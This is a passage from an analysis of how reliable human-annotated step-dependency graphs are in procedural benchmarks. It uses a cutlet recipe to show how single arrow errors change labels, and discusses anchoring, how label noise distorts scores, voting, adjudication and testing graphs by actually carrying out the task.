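Hasegawa and colleagues gave their annotators a fixed list of steps, so the 0.74 agreement doesn't reflect any disagreement about what the steps are. It compares two independent versions of each graph before the adjudicator settled the differences, so the final graphs may be more accurate. About 40% of the arrows connect a step to an added "start" or "end" node. Many of these follow from the other arrows, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 0.74 counts them. MATEO's 0.85 was measured differently, on the recipes its annotators had to pass as a test.

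### How one arrow changes several labels

Two graphs can have the same F1 score but differ greatly in how much they disagree with the correct graph about step order. The correct graph of the cutlet recipe has five arrows: beating the egg to coating (2→3), coating to frying (3→4), heating the oil to frying (1→4), frying to garnishing (4→6) and chopping the parsley to garnishing (5→6). The table compares this graph with four others.

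| Difference from the correct graph | F1 for arrows | Pairs with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out 5→6 | 0.89 | 14 of 15 |
| Leaves out 3→4 | 0.89 | 11 of 15 |
| Adds 4→5 | 0.91 | 11 of 15 |
| Adds 1→6, 2→4, 2→6 and 3→6 | 0.71 | 15 of 15 |

Without the arrow from coating to frying, no path leads from the egg or the coating to any later step. Four of the nine dependent pairs (2–4, 2–6, 3–4 and 3–6) become independent. The number of valid orders rises from 15 to 45, and in some of them the cook coats the cutlets after garnishing them.

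An annotator might add an arrow from frying to chopping the parsley (4→5) because the recipe lists them in that order. Every step that frying depends on then has to come before chopping the parsley too. Four of the six independent pairs (1–5, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–5) become dependent, and only three valid orders remain.

The last graph in the table has the lowest F1 but no wrong labels. Its extra arrows are shortcuts for paths that already exist, such as from beating the egg straight to frying. For a benchmark like CaT-Bench, agreement on which steps a path connects would be more useful than agreement on arrows. The shortcuts would still be a problem for MATEO, because it treats pairs with an arrow differently from pairs with only an indirect path.

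On average, leaving out one of the five correct arrows changes 2.8 labels, and adding an arrow in the listed order between two independent steps changes 1.8. Mistakes in the middle of a long chain change the most labels. Longer recipes have longer chains, so one mistake could affect many more questions.

### Why careful people disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because the question "Must this step come first?" has no definite answer until they know what the person wants to achieve, with what tools and to what standard.

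If the goal is only to make garnished cutlets, the cook can chop the parsley before or after frying, but if the cutlets have to reach the table hot, it makes sense to require chopping first. The two steps would then be dependent, in the reverse of the recipe's order. Whether one step depends on another also varies with the expected quality, as with the cutlets that turn out greasy because they start in cold oil.

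One example that Seminara and colleagues use to introduce their graphs is that a person has to release a bicycle's brakes before removing the wheel. Rim brakes often need releasing because the pads can block the tyre, but disc brakes don't. An annotator who pictures a bicycle with different brakes will draw a different graph without making a mistake.

How a task is divided into steps can also change the answer. Garnishing might mean putting the cutlets on a plate and sprinkling parsley on them, and only the sprinkling needs chopped parsley. If these are two steps, the cook can plate the cutlets before chopping the parsley, but if they are one step, the whole step has to wait until the parsley is chopped.

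A plain dependency graph also cannot show alternatives. *Ego-Exo4D* adds "or" and "either but not both" connections for this purpose. In its omelette example, the cook must melt butter or heat oil before pouring the eggs into the pan. If a question asks whether the cook must melt the butter first, the answer is "no" for the recipe in general but "yes" for a cook who has chosen butter.

The same graphs mark some steps as optional and others as repeatable. The cook can skip reducing the heat, but must meet its preconditions before doing it. Cracking eggs can be repeated until it is time to mix them. A yes-or-no question about two steps doesn't capture these distinctions, so two people who agree completely about how to make an omelette might still answer it differently.

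*How2Everything* (2026) shows how much annotator agreement depends on how the task is defined. Its annotators looked for critical failures in written how-to procedures, and their initial agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.273. After the team refined the guidelines several times, annotators agreed better on whether a procedure contained a critical failure than on where the first one was, for which alpha was only 0.307. Drawing a dependency graph is more like locating the first failure, because the annotator has to locate every dependency.

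### Telling mistakes from legitimate disagreement

A low agreement score doesn't show whether annotators made mistakes or had good reasons to differ. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate the two on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense.

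The researchers counted a label as a mistake if the people who had chosen it rejected all their own explanations for it. Annotators rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own explanations. Removing these raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Even then, the average item had 1.28 accepted labels, so much of the disagreement seems to have been legitimate. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these rates would be too high for an ordinary dataset.

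The method would suit dependency graphs well. For each arrow, the annotator would write down what the later step needs from the earlier one. "Frying needs cutlets with egg on them" would still justify an arrow on a second reading. "You chop the parsley while the cutlets rest" probably wouldn't, since it gives a convenient time to chop the parsley rather than a reason to wait. Annotators might never agree on an arrow from heating the oil to frying, because some would accept the greasy cutlets that cold oil produces.

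Missing arrows are harder to check this way because annotators write reasons only for the arrows they draw. Each annotator would need to see the arrows that others drew and explain why they had left them out.

### How a proposed answer influences the annotator

Correcting a draft graph is quicker than drawing one from nothing, but people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring in another task that involves drawing arrows, where annotators linked each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically.

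Five students with extensive training worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student drew the arrows from scratch and another reviewed them. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that draws such arrows automatically. This produced three answer keys for the same sentences:

| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn and reviewed by people | 87.3% | 87.2% |
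| Corrected from Turbo's output | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The two parsers scored equally well against annotations that people had drawn from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against annotations that people had made by correcting its own output. Both parsers also scored higher against annotations corrected from the other's output than against those drawn from scratch, because they made some of the same mistakes and the reviewers missed some of these. The corrected annotations were also less accurate. When the fifth student compared the versions without knowing their source, the student preferred the arrow drawn from scratch in 64% of disagreements with the annotations based on Turbo's output and 61% of those with the annotations based on RBG's.

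Language models have the same effect on people who review their suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of people who worked alone, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Complete agreement among five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested labels were highlighted. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its output.

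None of these experiments tested step order, so the effect there could be smaller or larger. But the effect is a reason for caution about high agreement between people who reviewed the same proposal, as ISO-Bench's annotators did when they accepted or rejected labels, because they may agree due to the proposal's influence.

The likely direction of the error is clearer for *Ego-Exo4D* because researchers made its graphs by correcting a draft based on common transitions between steps. If they corrected too little of the draft, most of the remaining errors would be cases where the graphs treat a usual order of steps as required.

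Seminara and colleagues avoided this for EgoProceL by not showing annotators the videos. Ten people filled in a questionnaire that listed the possible preconditions of each step, with "None of the above" as an option. A program checked the answers for contradictions and sent them back for revision. The final graphs include the preconditions that more than half the annotators chose.

When annotators work without the videos, a short step name can leave out details they need. This approach may also favour language models, which can draw on the same general knowledge of how tasks go. Llama 3.1 405B, which received only the step descriptions, did better on EgoProceL (an F1 of 0.59 for arrows) than on two cooking datasets, CaptainCook4D and EgoPER (0.55 and 0.51). The researchers' own method, which learned graphs from the order of steps in the videos, did worst on EgoProceL (0.72, compared with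 0.88 and 0.91). In the two cooking datasets, people had followed step orders generated from the graphs, which made the graphs easier to recover. The tasks also differ between datasets, so these results can't isolate the effect of hiding the videos from annotators.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a true accuracy of *a*, and a random share *e* of the gold labels are wrong. The model earns a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong. Its reported accuracy will be, on average,

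a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

This equals 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5). Random errors therefore pull every score towards 50% and shrink the difference between any two models' scores to 1 − 2e times its original size.

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

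These error rates are realistic, judging by other language tasks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets.

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores only 90%, and the gap between two models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% shrinks from ten points to eight. If each model answered a separate sample, telling the two apart would take about twice as many questions as with perfect labels, and about four and a half times as many with 20% of the labels wrong.

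Random label errors have little effect on weak models' scores. If 10% of ISO-Bench's labels were wrong at random, o3's true accuracy would be about 64% instead of 61%, so these errors can't explain why the 2025 models did badly. They matter much more for models with high scores. With 5% of the labels wrong, a model that makes mistakes on 2% of the questions would score 93.2%, and one that makes mistakes on 4% would score 91.4%.

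The formula no longer holds when the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In the cutlet recipe, the false arrow from frying to chopping the parsley would have these effects:

| Way of answering | Score with correct labels | Score with the false arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every dependency | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Always "yes" | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

A model that answers every question about the recipe correctly now scores lower than one that ignores the recipe. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions would bring the second model back to 50%, but the annotator's mistake about the parsley would still distort the scores. A model that reproduces the mistake would score 100%, while the one that answers correctly would average about 85%.

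People and language models could plausibly share mistakes of this kind because both learn from recipes that present steps in the usual order. If annotators take that order to be necessary, the benchmark will reward models that make the same mistake. Collecting more questions reduces the uncertainty in the scores, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of the models.

### Reducing errors in the graphs

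The easiest improvement is to write clearer instructions, which could specify the goal, the available equipment and the standard the result has to meet. For the cutlets, annotators might be told to assume that one cook with an ordinary pan wants the cutlets crisp and hot. Annotators would still disagree on some cases, but they would at least be answering the same question.

Majority voting among several annotators works well against careless mistakes. If each annotator independently gets 10% of the pairs wrong, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% of pairs and a majority of five on 0.9%. In *iTAG* (2026), 11 annotators voted on every possible arrow in causal graphs based on texts, and an arrow needed at least six votes to be included. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79, but they were drawing causal links between concepts, which is a different task from ordering steps.

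Majority voting increases the error rate when most annotators share a misunderstanding. Suppose 70% of people would mistake the usual order of two steps for a required one. A single annotator would get the label wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of 11 about 92%. Voting on each arrow separately can also create a cycle that no individual annotator drew, which is why Seminara and colleagues checked the finished graphs by hand.

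Adjudication can be as accurate as a third vote with less work. Two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 10% of the pairs will disagree on 18% of them. If an equally reliable adjudicator decides only those cases, the final error rate is 2.8%, the same as for a majority vote of three. The adjudicator never sees the 1% of pairs that both annotators got wrong, and that share will be much higher if they tend to make the same mistakes.

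Someone who knows the task well can help settle disputes about a dependency graph. For *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents, Claude drafted graphs from recordings of professionals at work. The drafts often had errors in arrows and step names. Four researchers corrected them and, when a dependency remained ambiguous, asked the professional who had done the task. Similarly, a cook could explain whether chopping the parsley last was necessary or just convenient.

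Models can also help find suspicious labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, over two thirds of the labels that language models marked as wrong with more than 95% confidence were in fact wrong. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether models can write and check the explanations in the two-round method that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. People who recheck a flagged arrow should not see the model's answer first, because it could anchor their judgment. This search will still miss errors that the model and the annotators both make.

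When annotators have good reasons to disagree, forcing a single answer throws away useful information. A benchmark could publish the share of annotators who considered each arrow necessary. EgoProceL already has ten answers to each question, but its majority vote treats a precondition that six people chose the same as one that all ten chose. With graded labels, researchers could report a model's accuracy on the unanimous pairs separately and check whether it is less confident on the divided ones. But a vote of nine to one is still ambiguous, because the one person may have made a mistake or thought of something the others missed.

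An "unclear" option is simpler, but annotators may choose it because they don't know the dish, because the step is badly worded, or because the answer depends on the equipment. Weber-Genzel and colleagues allowed "I don't know" and received it 331 times for 500 items, then left those answers out of the second round. For step order, "it depends" should be a separate choice, with a space to write what it depends on. Adding that condition to the text could turn those pairs of steps into better questions.

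The most direct way to check a dependency graph is to carry out the task. CaptainCook4D and EgoPER come close to this, because people cooked in orders that the researchers had generated from the graphs. If an arrow is missing, some of these orders should fail, as when the graph allows frying before coating. But the orders can't reveal an unnecessary arrow, because they always follow the graph, and testing an arrow requires someone to deliberately do the steps in the order it forbids.

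For the cutlets, seven dishes would in principle be enough to test the whole graph. Two dishes cooked in different valid orders can cover both directions of all six independent pairs, and five more would each break one arrow while respecting the others. If a dish turns out well with an arrow broken, that arrow was unnecessary. A bad result is weaker evidence that the arrow is needed, because the cook may have made an unrelated mistake, so failures would need repeating. Judging whether the cutlets are good enough brings back the disagreement about standards, but comparing two cooked cutlets is easier than imagining how they would turn out.

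Trying out a doubtful step order is easier with take-apart toys than with food, because anyone can undo a failed attempt and start again. The 81 toys in ProMQA-Assembly have about ten steps each, so a person could try many of the doubtful orders in an afternoon.

A simulator could try thousands of step orders, but only under the rules its programmers gave it. If those rules require hot oil for frying, every attempt with cold oil will fail, whatever would happen in a real pan. Simulation is most useful where the rules come from measurable facts, such as whether one part of a toy blocks another. In a simulated kitchen, many of the rules would be another set of human judgements about what each step needs.
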